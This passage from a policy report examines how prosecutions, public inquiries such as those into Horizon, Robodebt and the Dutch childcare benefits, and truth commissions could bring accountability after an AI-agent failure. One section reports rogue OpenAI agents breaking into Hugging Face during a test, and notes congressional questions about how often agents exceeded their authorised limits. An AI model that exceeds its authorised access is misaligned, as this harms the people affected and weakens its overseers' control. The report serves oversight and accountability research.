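There is little evidence that prosecution prevents disasters, mainly because both are rare. Research on ordinary crime finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. *What Works?*, a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found little evidence that punishment alone reduces corporate offending, and better results where authorities combined several measures.

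The evidence for inspections is stronger. In California, workplaces given random safety inspections later had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces that were not inspected. Publicity also seems to help. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) estimated that one press release about a workplace's safety violations improved compliance nearby as much as 210 inspections would. These studies concern common hazards, such as falls and unguarded machines, so they may be weak evidence about a company taking a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe.

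The record of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, is discouraging. A jury convicted it in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing investigators after a gas explosion that killed eight people. It was still on probation in 2018 when one of its worn-out power lines started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and none of its managers went to prison. A fine of that size would have little effect on a leading AI developer.

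The threat of prison could deter executives whose company would go bankrupt before it paid for all the harm, so it partly addresses the judgment-proof problem. But executives know that prison sentences are rare. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied 306 deferred prosecution and similar agreements with American companies from 2001 to 2014. He found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases, and that most of those charged were not senior. The threat of prison also discourages witnesses from talking to safety investigators. Promising them immunity may persuade them to talk, but their testimony can then ruin a prosecution.

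### Officials who waive checks

The official who waived the grid test would be in serious legal trouble if they had taken a bribe or signed a record they knew to be false. An honest waiver within the official's powers is much harder to prosecute. In England, the old offence of misconduct in public office requires wilful misconduct or neglect so serious that it abuses the public's trust. A prosecutor might have a case if the official had ignored written warnings from the regulator's engineers that the agent was unsafe without the test. A British bill of September 2025 proposed to replace this offence with clearer ones, including one for officials who breach a duty to prevent death or serious injury.

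Few such prosecutions succeed. After officials in Michigan switched the city of Flint to a corrosive water supply in 2014, lead contaminated the water and at least 12 people died of Legionnaires' disease. In 2021 prosecutors charged the former governor with wilful neglect of duty and the former state health director with involuntary manslaughter. The prosecutors had used an unusual procedure in which a single judge issued the charges, and in 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that the judge had no power to do so. The last of these cases ended in 2023 without a trial.

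Italy did convict an official after an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila in 2009. Days before the earthquake, experts had met to assess a series of tremors, and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, had told a television interviewer that there was no danger. In 2012 a court sentenced him and six scientists to six years in prison for manslaughter. Appeal judges later cleared the scientists. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction because some victims had stayed indoors after hearing his reassurances, but reduced his sentence to two years. By that reasoning, the grid official would face more legal risk for telling the public that the agent was safe than for waiving the test.

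## Public inquiries into failed automated systems

A public inquiry is a temporary official body that reports publicly on a failure and can usually compel witnesses. It can ask an official why they waived a safety test, even if they acted honestly and so are unlikely to end up in court. It can also ask the official's minister and the firm that wanted the waiver about the decision.

Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have all held inquiries after officials trusted a computer system over the people it was harming. None of the three systems was an AI agent, and Australia's did little more than divide a year's income by 26. But the inquiries obtained years of internal documents, which show how suppliers, public bodies and ministries behave when a system they depend on is failing.

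### How a statutory inquiry works

In Britain, the minister who sets up an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 appoints its chair, often a retired judge, and writes its terms of reference, which define what it will investigate. When the government announced an inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon software in 2020, the terms left out the Post Office's prosecutions of its branch managers, and the main victims' group refused to take part. In 2021 the government widened the terms and gave the inquiry statutory powers. An inquiry into the blackout would not examine the regulator's waiver if its terms covered only the agent's performance.

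The chair can order people to produce documents and testify under oath, and refusing without a good excuse is a crime. Witnesses can still decline to incriminate themselves, and organisations can withhold confidential legal advice. The Post Office waived its right to withhold that advice. An AI developer facing billions in claims probably would not, although its lawyers' advice before the launch might be the best evidence of what it knew.

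Hearings are normally public. Victims and the main organisations can become "core participants", whose lawyers see the evidence in advance and can suggest questions. Before publication, the chair must warn anyone the report will criticise and let them reply, which is fair but can delay the report by months.

The Act forbids an inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, because witnesses do not have the protections of a trial. The report can still state facts from which readers will draw their own conclusions. Its recommendations are not binding, and the Act does not require the government to respond to them.

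Australia's royal commissions work in much the same way. In the Netherlands, parliament can run an inquiry itself, and its members can question witnesses under oath.

| | Horizon, Britain | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Fujitsu | Mostly in-house | Mostly in-house |
| Deploying body | Post Office | Department of Human Services | Tax authority |
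| Overseeing ministry | Business ministry | Department of Social Services | Ministry of Finance |
| People harmed | About 10,000 eligible for compensation, including about 1,000 convicted | Almost 400,000 who paid money | 43,753 recognised parents, plus their children |
| First warning | 2000, from branch managers | 2014, from government lawyers | 2017, from a tax authority lawyer |
| Start of inquiry | 2020 | 2022 | 2020 |

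### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999 in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing. The Post Office told subpostmasters to make up the shortfalls themselves, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting, using its own investigators and lawyers. Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble.

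By the time the inquiry began, the public already knew that the Horizon software was unreliable. *Computer Weekly* had been reporting on it since 2009. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The inquiry mainly added evidence about who had known. In January 2024 Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, accepted that people at the company had known about bugs since Horizon was introduced. The inquiry also saw evidence that the Post Office had edited statements by Fujitsu witnesses for use in prosecutions.

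The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covered the harm to victims and their compensation, and deferred the main account of who was responsible. But it found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate. It also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, a figure that no court had tried to establish.

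The three organisations had different failings. Fujitsu knew most about the faults, but it had a valuable contract to protect. The Post Office decided whom to prosecute and strongly influenced what the courts heard about Horizon. The business ministry owned the Post Office on the public's behalf, and for years it treated complaints as a matter for the company. The ministry was more an owner than a regulator, so it is an imperfect model for an AI regulator, but it relied on the Post Office's assurances as a regulator might rely on a grid operator's. Each organisation could say that another was responsible for checking. For AI, the simplest remedy would be to require the developer to report known faults directly to the regulator as well as to its customer.

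Compensation has taken years. The Post Office paid £57.75 million to settle the High Court case in 2019, but about £46 million of that went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the claim. A television drama about the scandal, broadcast in January 2024, prompted more action than four years of litigation and hearings had. Within five months, Parliament had passed a law quashing the convictions of hundreds of people at once. By June 2025, compensation schemes had paid about £1 billion to some 7,300 people.

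Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes compensation as still slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers. In June 2026, MPs on the business and trade committee asked ministers to clear the remaining claims in the largest scheme by the end of the year, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. They also wanted Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately". More than two years earlier, Patterson had accepted a moral obligation to contribute.

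The 2024 law did not cover about 100 subpostmasters whom the welfare ministry had prosecuted for benefit fraud with help from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the ministry's review of those convictions was still unfinished in July.

Paula Vennells, who ran the Post Office from 2012 to 2019, gave up an honour from the Queen. The police opened an investigation in 2020 and later expanded it nationwide. By mid-2025 they had identified seven suspects and were looking at perjury and perverting the course of justice, but they did not plan to seek charges until the inquiry had finished reporting. Waiting lets detectives use the inquiry's findings, but it also means any trial would concern events up to 25 years old.

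One legal rule made it easier to prosecute subpostmasters. Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could not produce such evidence because Fujitsu and the Post Office held it. The government began consulting on changes to the rule in January 2025. The current rule would be particularly bad for cases involving AI agents, which can make mistakes without any malfunction that an outsider could point to.

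### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. The tax records showed annual income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The system spread the annual figure evenly across the year and treated any difference from the reported income as an overpayment. A student who worked all summer and claimed benefits in term time would appear to owe money. People who disagreed had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. The scheme took more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, as SBS's *News in Brief* reports, and several suicides have been linked to it.

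The Australian government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt its Robodebt scheme had calculated by averaging income was unlawful. It then settled a class action by refunding the money and adding A$112 million. Approving the settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a massive failure of public administration. But he did not think the evidence showed that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and said a "stuff-up" is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

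The royal commission, which a new government set up in 2022, obtained much better evidence. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that the method would be unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal still went to Cabinet in 2015 with the statement that no legislation was needed. The victims' lawyers used the commission's evidence to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. This is the clearest example of an inquiry helping claimants, although the commission was not allowed to decide whether anyone was liable.

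Individuals faced milder consequences. According to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, an official taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department, committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice. She had resigned from a later government post in 2023.

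The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision after its inspector found that its head, who knew one of the six, had not properly stepped aside. The investigation began in April 2025 and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. The report came out in March 2026. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme.

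The Ombudsman's 2017 report did not challenge the legality of Robodebt, and the government cited it in the scheme's defence. A regulator that depends on a deployer for its information could similarly issue a report that the deployer cites to defend an unsafe AI agent.

The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions made to it can't be used in a criminal trial. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, criticises this and the lack of public hearings in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Her criticism about the hearings is reasonable, because the public did not know who the six people investigated were until the report came out (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

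One of the six was Scott Morrison, minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The royal commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. The NACC cleared him of corrupt conduct. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) argues that it also cleared him of misleading Cabinet. Two official bodies with strong powers therefore reached different views of his conduct, three years apart. An inquiry's criticism of a named person can do as much damage as a verdict, and there is usually no appeal on the merits.

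### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. For years it demanded the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. It chose which claims to check with software that learned from past cases, and one factor the software used was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Staff then investigated some groups of parents as if they were all fraudsters.

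In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored it. The national ombudsman published a critical report that August, and two journalists, at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, kept reporting on the case. Palmen's memo finally got proper attention in November 2020, when a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public. The committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a month later.

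The committee faulted not only the tax authority but also ministers and parliament, for wanting a harsh law against fraud, and the administrative courts, for upholding the all-or-nothing repayments for years. Those rulings explain why litigation had revealed so little. The whole government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for much of what it does. The data protection regulator did fine it, but the fines came to only about €6 million and were paid out of public money.

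This was much the fastest of the three inquiries, and it had the largest political effect. Compensation has been another matter. The government promised at least €30,000 to each victim before it had any reliable way of deciding who was one. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the Dutch lower house, gives the results up to the end of 2025:

- The state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. A quick first check had wrongly rejected 14,805 parents whom the full review later accepted.
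- Recognised parents received about €40,400 each on average after the full review.
- The operation had cost about €6.9 billion, but only about €1.7 billion of that was basic compensation to parents. Much of the rest went on clearing debts, other support and running the scheme.
- Judges had ordered the compensation office to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times. It missed the date in 14,083 of them, or almost four in five.

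Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents. In her July letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), she concedes that the system was never equipped for so many claims. A month earlier, the highest administrative court had ruled that fining the state for each late decision no longer sped up its decisions. Parents can also claim for further losses, such as a lost home or business, and the ministry expects about 26,000 to do so. Under the original procedure, the queue would have taken at least another ten to twenty years to clear.

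The government created quicker routes, but four in five parents choose the slower of the two main ones, where they tell their story to a foundation. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation closes about 300 claims a month but needs to close at least 675. The target for finishing is the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government is expected to miss the target, and that Palmen told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The government also sent parliament a bill that month to clarify the steps and deadlines, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

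Some victims feel betrayed a second time. The state had promised to review the case of every affected child taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) found in September that the reviews would not happen for now.

Whether the scheme paid too many people is also disputed. The newspaper *NRC* reported in June that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without being victims, and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings about it. The ministry will not ask for the money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Palmen calls the *NRC* report incorrect and incomplete. She also says only reassessing every parent could settle the question, but she refuses to order this because it would cause delay and distress. Her decision is humane,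 but it leaves *NRC*'s figure neither proved nor disproved.

The dispute arose partly from bad records. The authority had stopped some parents' benefits because they had supposedly not answered its letters, and it later could not show that it had sent any. Records found since show that it sent standard letters, but not whether or how the parents replied. An AI deployer that keeps good logs of its agent's decisions would save both the victims and itself a lot of time and money.

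### How far the cases carry over to AI

In all three scandals, the people harmed had to prove that the computer was wrong, and each person's case seemed isolated. An AI system that wrongly refused benefits or loans could cause harm in the same way and for as long. Nobody could deny that a blackout had happened, however, so the inquiry would start within months. Witnesses' memories would be fresh, but the developer and the grid operator would also have the most to lose from speaking frankly at that point.

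These cases are more useful for learning what officials hide than how software fails. Few of the important discoveries were about software, and most concerned things like a legal opinion, an ignored memo and edited witness statements. After the blackout, an independent safety investigator would be better at finding out why the agent acted as it did, while a public inquiry would be better at finding out why the regulator waived the test. The two could share one factual record to avoid duplicating work.

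The cases are less informative about developers, because only Horizon had an important outside supplier, and that supplier, Fujitsu, was a contractor following a customer's specification. A leading AI developer sells the same model to thousands of customers and knows far more about it than any of them, so an inquiry that treated the developer as a minor witness would miss most of what happened.

### Whether governments act on the recommendations

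Nobody has reliable figures on how many inquiry recommendations governments carry out, partly because few people check. Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard (2017) found in *How Public Inquiries Can Lead to Change* that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries Britain had held since 1990. A House of Lords committee complained about the same problem in 2024 and proposed a permanent committee to monitor what governments do after an inquiry.

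Implemented recommendations are hard to count, even when someone tries. Australia's royal commission into the deaths of Aboriginal people in custody made 339 recommendations in 1991. In 2018 the consultancy Deloitte reported that governments had fully implemented 64% of them. A group of academics objected that the review relied on governments' own accounts of what they had done and paid too little attention to whether those actions had worked. Over the same period, Indigenous people's share of the prison population had roughly doubled, to more than a quarter.

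In *Public Inquiries, Policy Learning, and the Threat of Future Crises* (2018), the political scientist Alastair Stark compared inquiries in four countries and concluded that they lead to more useful reform than their reputation suggests. But four inquiries are a small sample, and all followed disasters that had already put governments under pressure to act.

The government accepted nearly all of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the recommendations on preparing budget proposals and responding to the Ombudsman are now in place. But the government refused to make Cabinet documents easier to obtain under freedom of information law, which was the change most likely to expose a similar scheme early.

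Britain now publishes a running list of the Horizon inquiry's recommendations and what has happened to each. The list, the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), first appeared in March and had been updated twice by October. Publishing it costs very little and makes neglect easier to see. It would be better if someone other than the government decided when a recommendation was complete.

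### The duty of candour

The Horizon inquiry had to postpone hearings because the Post Office kept finding documents that it should already have handed over. An inquiry's power to compel evidence is much less useful if it does not know what evidence exists. Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which the government introduced in September 2025, is meant to address this problem. It would also replace the offence of misconduct in public office. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died and the police falsely blamed the fans.

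The bill would place a duty of candour on public authorities and officials. They would have to tell an inquiry, unprompted, that they hold relevant information, and help it even where that damages their own position. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly broke the duty could go to prison for up to two years. Misleading the public would be a separate offence. The bill stalled in January 2026 over how the duty should apply to the intelligence services.

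After the blackout, the official who waived the test would have to volunteer any memo arguing against the waiver. The bill would also apply to some private bodies that had responsibilities to the public in connection with the event, probably including the grid operator but less clearly a developer that only supplied the software. Legislators who want the duty to work in AI cases should name developers in the bill.

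The duty's effect is harder to predict. The officials who misled Australia's Cabinet and Ombudsman were already breaking rules. A criminal penalty might have deterred them, but it might also have led them to write less down. The duty would probably have the most effect on the larger number of people who know something awkward but say nothing until they are asked. A junior engineer, for example, could cite it when refusing a manager's request to leave out a document.

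### Calls for a congressional inquiry into AI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to several demands for Congress to investigate. Ten days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, dozens of campaign groups and academics signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They argued that the incident resulted from OpenAI's decisions, since it had designed the test and controlled the safeguards. Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) called for an inquiry into systemic failures, with the goal of regulation.

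On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking it to publish its logs and answer 23 questions within two weeks. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that another letter, with 22 signatures, went to Anthropic. The letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) covers much of what METR's terms had excluded. It asks whether anyone had warned the company, whether its monitoring was switched on, and whether the safeguards required by its safety policy were in place before the test began. It also says that in February OpenAI released a model it had rated as high risk for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misalignment that the policy prescribed. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model could not act on its own for long periods.

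These are good questions, but the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer. A committee with majority support can do so by subpoena. A subpoena would have made it harder for Sam Altman to stay away from the Senate hearing in September, although Congress can take months or years to enforce one against a determined witness. The year before, Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which the House would turn its AI task force into a select committee that could put witnesses under oath, hold public hearings and employ its own specialist staff (Lieu, 2025).

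In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026), a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, proposes a bipartisan commission to work out what the government's role should be, what to require of developers and deployers, how they should share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. The commission would issue its first report within six months. Its members would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts and AI developers.

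Baird's main precedent is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had five members from each party and could issue subpoenas. It subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration and the military, and the recordings it obtained showed that officials had given a false account of how the air defences responded that morning. The members unanimously agreed on a report in July 2004, and Congress responded by reorganising the intelligence agencies that December.

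The 9/11 Commission is a weaker precedent in other respects. Almost 3,000 people had died, yet it took 14 months to create the commission because the White House resisted until pressure from the victims' families prevailed. A near miss that hurt nobody creates much less pressure. In December 2005, when the former commissioners graded the government on how well it had carried out their recommendations, they gave several Fs, and the highest grade was a single A-minus.

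The September 11 Commission also investigated a specific event before it recommended anything. Baird's commission would mainly design policy, so it makes sense to include developers, who know the technology. It would be a mistake to have the same people investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, since some might be judging their own employers or competitors. Congress could ask a committee to establish the facts about the July incident and a separate commission to propose the rules.

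Baird recalls that in 2002, before the September 11 Commission existed, a task force at the Markle Foundation, which she then led, spent six months working out how intelligence agencies could share information. Agencies started adopting its ideas before the commission took them up. Researchers could similarly draft the terms of reference for an AI inquiry now and list the records developers would have to keep for it.

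A congressional investigation would be worthwhile even if it never settled who was to blame for what happened in July. As Liu describes, Senator Andy Kim pointed out at the September hearing that policymakers do not know how many incidents involving AI agents go unreported. In their thirteenth question, the House Democrats ask OpenAI how often its internal agents exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events it disclosed to anyone. Every leading developer should have to answer the same question under oath.

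## Truth commissions and the evidence on their effects

Unlike most public inquiries, a truth commission covers many separate abuses, sometimes over decades, and relies heavily on testimony from victims and perpetrators. Argentina set up the first well-known one in 1983, after a military government had made thousands of people disappear, and dozens of countries have followed. Almost all the evidence on their effects comes from countries recovering from dictatorship or civil war.

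### South Africa's three committees

South Africa's parliament created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1995, a year after the election that ended apartheid, the country's system of white rule. Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired the commission, which had three committees. It investigated killings, abductions, torture and severe ill-treatment by the state and its opponents between 1960 and 1994.

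The Committee on Human Rights Violations took statements from about 21,000 people and heard roughly a tenth of them in public, in town halls and churches across the country. Investigators checked the statements, and the committee decided who counted as a victim. The Amnesty Committee could free people from prosecution and civil suits if they fully disclosed their politically motivated crimes. The Committee on Reparation and Rehabilitation worked out what the state should do for the victims.

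The work of one committee often helped another. Police officers seeking amnesty revealed where they had buried activists they had killed, and the commission exhumed about 50 bodies. Some families who had told the first committee about a missing relative learned what had happened from a killer who appeared before the second.

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard from thousands of victims. It also held hearings on whole professions, including doctors, journalists and judges, to find out how each had helped sustain apartheid. The judges declined to appear in person and sent written submissions. A criminal court could not have done most of this work, because it tries particular defendants on particular charges, and victims speak mainly to answer lawyers' questions. A public inquiry can look at wider causes, but it usually hears far more from officials than from the people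 they harmed.

The commission delivered its main report in October 1998. The African National Congress (ANC), which had fought apartheid and now governed, went to court to stop publication because the report also criticised the party's own abuses, but it lost. F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, got the commission to black out a finding about him. These fights suggest how much the text mattered. ICTJ's *Reports That Transform* (2025), a guide for people who write such reports, warns that the public judges every inquiry by the quality of its final report.

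### Comparisons between countries

Political scientists have tried to test whether truth commissions make later abuses less likely. In *Does Transitional Justice Work?*, Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2009) compared 91 transitions from authoritarian rule between 1970 and 2004. They measured human rights on the Political Terror Scale, which rates state violence on five levels, and democracy with Freedom House ratings. Trials alone and amnesties alone made no statistically significant difference. Truth commissions alone were associated with worse scores. Only trials combined with amnesties, with or without a truth commission, were associated with better scores.

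The same researchers' explanation, in *The Justice Balance* (2010), is that trials provide accountability while amnesties stop powerful people from wrecking the new democracy. *When Truth Commissions Improve Human Rights* (2010), written with Eric Wiebelhaus-Brahm, suggests why a commission alone might fail. It does little for stability because perpetrators do not trust it to protect them from prosecution, and little for accountability because it cannot punish them. In Brazil, the armed forces reacted aggressively to the plan for a commission. In Chile, the commission did not improve human rights at first, but the information it collected contributed to later court cases that did.

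Wiebelhaus-Brahm also published a book that year with conflicting results. Case studies of four countries, including South Africa and Chile, suggested that commissions had helped human rights, but a statistical comparison of many more countries suggested that they had done harm.

One likely reason is that the conditions that lead a country to set up a truth commission also affect its later record. A government is more likely to set one up after terrible abuses, or when the army is still too strong for trials, and such a country may go on to have a bad record whatever its commission does. The bias can also run the other way. Independent judges and a strong human rights movement may lead a country both to hold a commission and to improve.

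The most careful attempt to deal with this problem is Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues' *Behind Bars and Bargains* (2019), which covers 111 democratic transitions in 89 countries. It examined how rights changed within each transition and weighted the data to compare countries with similar courts, neighbours and records of abuse. Ten prosecutions were associated with a gain of about 0.3 points on a 0-to-8 scale of protection against torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment, and ten guilty verdicts with a gain of about 0.6. Each amnesty was associated with a gain of about 0.14 points on a similar scale for civil and political rights.

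These effects are small. By comparison, the outbreak of a civil war was associated with a loss of 1.4 points on the first scale. The study did not test truth commissions, so it is not evidence for or against them. It found no sign that trials and amnesties reinforce each other, which weakens the earlier theory about combinations from Olsen, Payne and Reiter, who also helped write this study.

The newest results are more favorable to truth commissions. They come from a database of more than 190 countries from 1970 to 2020, which Dancy, Thoms and colleagues (2025) describe in *Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database*. *New trends in transitional justice*, written by members of that team for Open Global Rights, reports that truth commissions, prosecutions and reparations are all associated with declines in violent repression in new or struggling democracies. In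 99 countries affected by civil war, however, commissions did not seem to make renewed fighting less likely, while holding ten trials was associated with a probability of renewed war about 25% lower after ten years of peace.

The estimated effect of truth commissions on repression has changed from harmful to helpful across studies by overlapping groups of researchers, which is a reason to be cautious about the latest estimate too. Part of the problem is deciding which bodies count as truth commissions. *What is a Truth Commission and Why Does it Matter?* identified more than 70 that might qualify and attributed inconsistent findings to the lack of an agreed definition. Some critics also suspect that the people who build transitional justice databases are really activists, a charge that Dancy and Sikkink (2023) respond to in *The Data of Transitional Justice*. The changing results are some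 evidence against the charge, since activists would have been unlikely to start by reporting that truth commissions do harm.

Democracy Paradox's *Guillermo Trejo on Accountability, Impunity, and the Fate of New Democracies* (2026) introduces *Accountability Shock*, a book in which Trejo and two co-authors argue that dealing with past abuses prevents wars between criminal groups in new democracies. In an earlier study of 76 countries, Trejo and colleagues found lower murder rates where there had been a strong truth commission. They attribute this to the fact that soldiers and police officers who escape exposure often go on to work for gangs or protect them. If they are right, truth commissions reduce violence partly by removing particular people from positions of power.

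Taken together, these studies give more support to trials than to truth commissions, and more to commissions that work alongside trials than to those that replace them.

### Whether the truth reconciled South Africans

Tutu's commission assumed that knowing the truth about apartheid would help South Africans live together. The political scientist James Gibson tested this with a survey of more than 3,700 people in 2000 and 2001. He reported in *Does Truth Lead to Reconciliation?* (2004) that people who accepted the commission's account of the past were more likely to have reconciled attitudes towards other racial groups.

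Hagan and Kutnjak Ivković (2006), reviewing Gibson's book *Overcoming Apartheid*, note that accepting the truth had an estimated effect on reconciliation of 0.53 among white respondents but only 0.23 among Black Africans. More than half of white respondents were at least somewhat reconciled, against about a third of Black Africans. One plausible explanation is that many white people had known little about the violence, while Black South Africans had less to learn because they had lived through it.

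Gibson questioned people only once, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A white South African who already welcomed majority rule would have found the commission's account easier to accept. Gibson used a statistical technique to argue that truth led to reconciliation, but conceded that tracking the same people over time would be more convincing. In *The contributions of truth to reconciliation* (2006), Gibson asked whether the process was a product of South Africa's particular circumstances, in which case another country could copy the commission without getting the same result.

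David Backer followed the same group of victims of apartheid-era abuses over time. According to *How Does Transitional Justice Affect Lived Experiences of Individuals and Communities?* (Peters and Esala, 2026), these victims at first strongly supported the commission, including its amnesties, as a practical way to end the conflict. Several years later their support had fallen, and they had come to see the amnesties as unfair and were unhappy with how much of the truth the commission had recovered. A survey of the general public soon after a commission reports may therefore make it look more successful than the victims will eventually judge it to be.

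Peters and Esala reviewed 103 studies of individuals and communities, and the findings were much less favourable than those from comparisons between countries. In several countries, people said that trials, commissions and reparations had made little difference to their lives, and some had not heard of them.

Two of the experiments in the review tested trust in government by asking people about hypothetical policies. In the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, trust fell if the government exposed officials who had collaborated with the old regime but neither punished them nor made them confess. In Guatemala, people trusted the government more if it proposed trials or reparations than if it proposed a truth commission. Both results suggest that exposing wrongdoing does little for trust if the wrongdoers face no consequences, though hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would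 feel in practice.

### The Sierra Leone experiment

The best evidence on truth-telling itself comes from Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 people. Much of the violence was between neighbours. A national truth commission heard over 7,000 statements but reached few people in the countryside, so a local organisation called Fambul Tok ("Family Talk") held its own forums. After months of preparation, people from up to ten villages gathered for a two-day bonfire ceremony. Victims described what had happened to them, and perpetrators admitted what they had done and asked for forgiveness. No one was prosecuted or given money.

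Economists Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi randomly chose 50 of 100 groups of villages to hold forums. Random choice solves the selection problem, because the two sets of villages should otherwise be alike on average. They surveyed more than 2,000 people at least nine months after the ceremonies, and some of them again after 31 months. The results below come from J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone* and the team's full report, *Can the wounds of war be healed?* (2018).

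| Outcome | Villages with forums, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Forgiveness of perpetrators | Higher, by about 30% of the gap in forgiveness between people who had lost a relative in the war and people who had not |
| Trust in former fighters | 22% higher according to J-PAL, 9% higher in the full report |
| Trust in the community generally | No significant change |
| Social networks | 11% stronger |
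| Signs of clinical post-traumatic stress disorder | 11% of people, against 8% |
| Depression | 47% more common |
| Anxiety | 37% more common |

People in these villages also joined more community groups and gave more to shared projects. The gains and the harms both lasted nearly three years.

In a 2015 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi set out two rival predictions. If telling the truth heals people, forgiveness and mental health should improve together. If communities and their members recover through separate processes, one could improve while the other got worse. Forgiveness increased while mental health worsened, consistent with the second prediction. People can forgive an attacker and still suffer from being reminded of the attack.

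The increase in post-traumatic stress amounts to about three extra people in every hundred. This harm is serious because the forums affected whole villages, including people who had only listened, and Sierra Leone had almost no mental health care. The researchers suggest combining such forums with continuing counselling, though they did not test this.

The forums were also cheap. Casey and Glennerster (2016), in *Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, put the cost at about $200 per location, whereas a $5,000 development programme in the same country had failed to improve trust or cooperation. They warn that the result might not carry over to ethnic conflicts, since the war in Sierra Leone did not divide people along ethnic lines. An AI disaster differs from that war even more, because the villagers had to go on living next to the people who had attacked them, while a family who lost someone in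 the blackout need never meet the engineer who built the agent.

### Witnesses in Rwanda

After the 1994 genocide, Rwanda used village courts called *gacaca* to try more than a million cases. Unlike truth commissions, these courts could send people to prison, but they too depended on survivors telling their stories in front of neighbours. In 2006 Karen Brounéus surveyed 1,200 Rwandan adults. Her 2010 paper, *The Trauma of Truth Telling*, reports that people who had testified had more depression and post-traumatic stress than people who had not, after allowing for gender and the traumas they had experienced.

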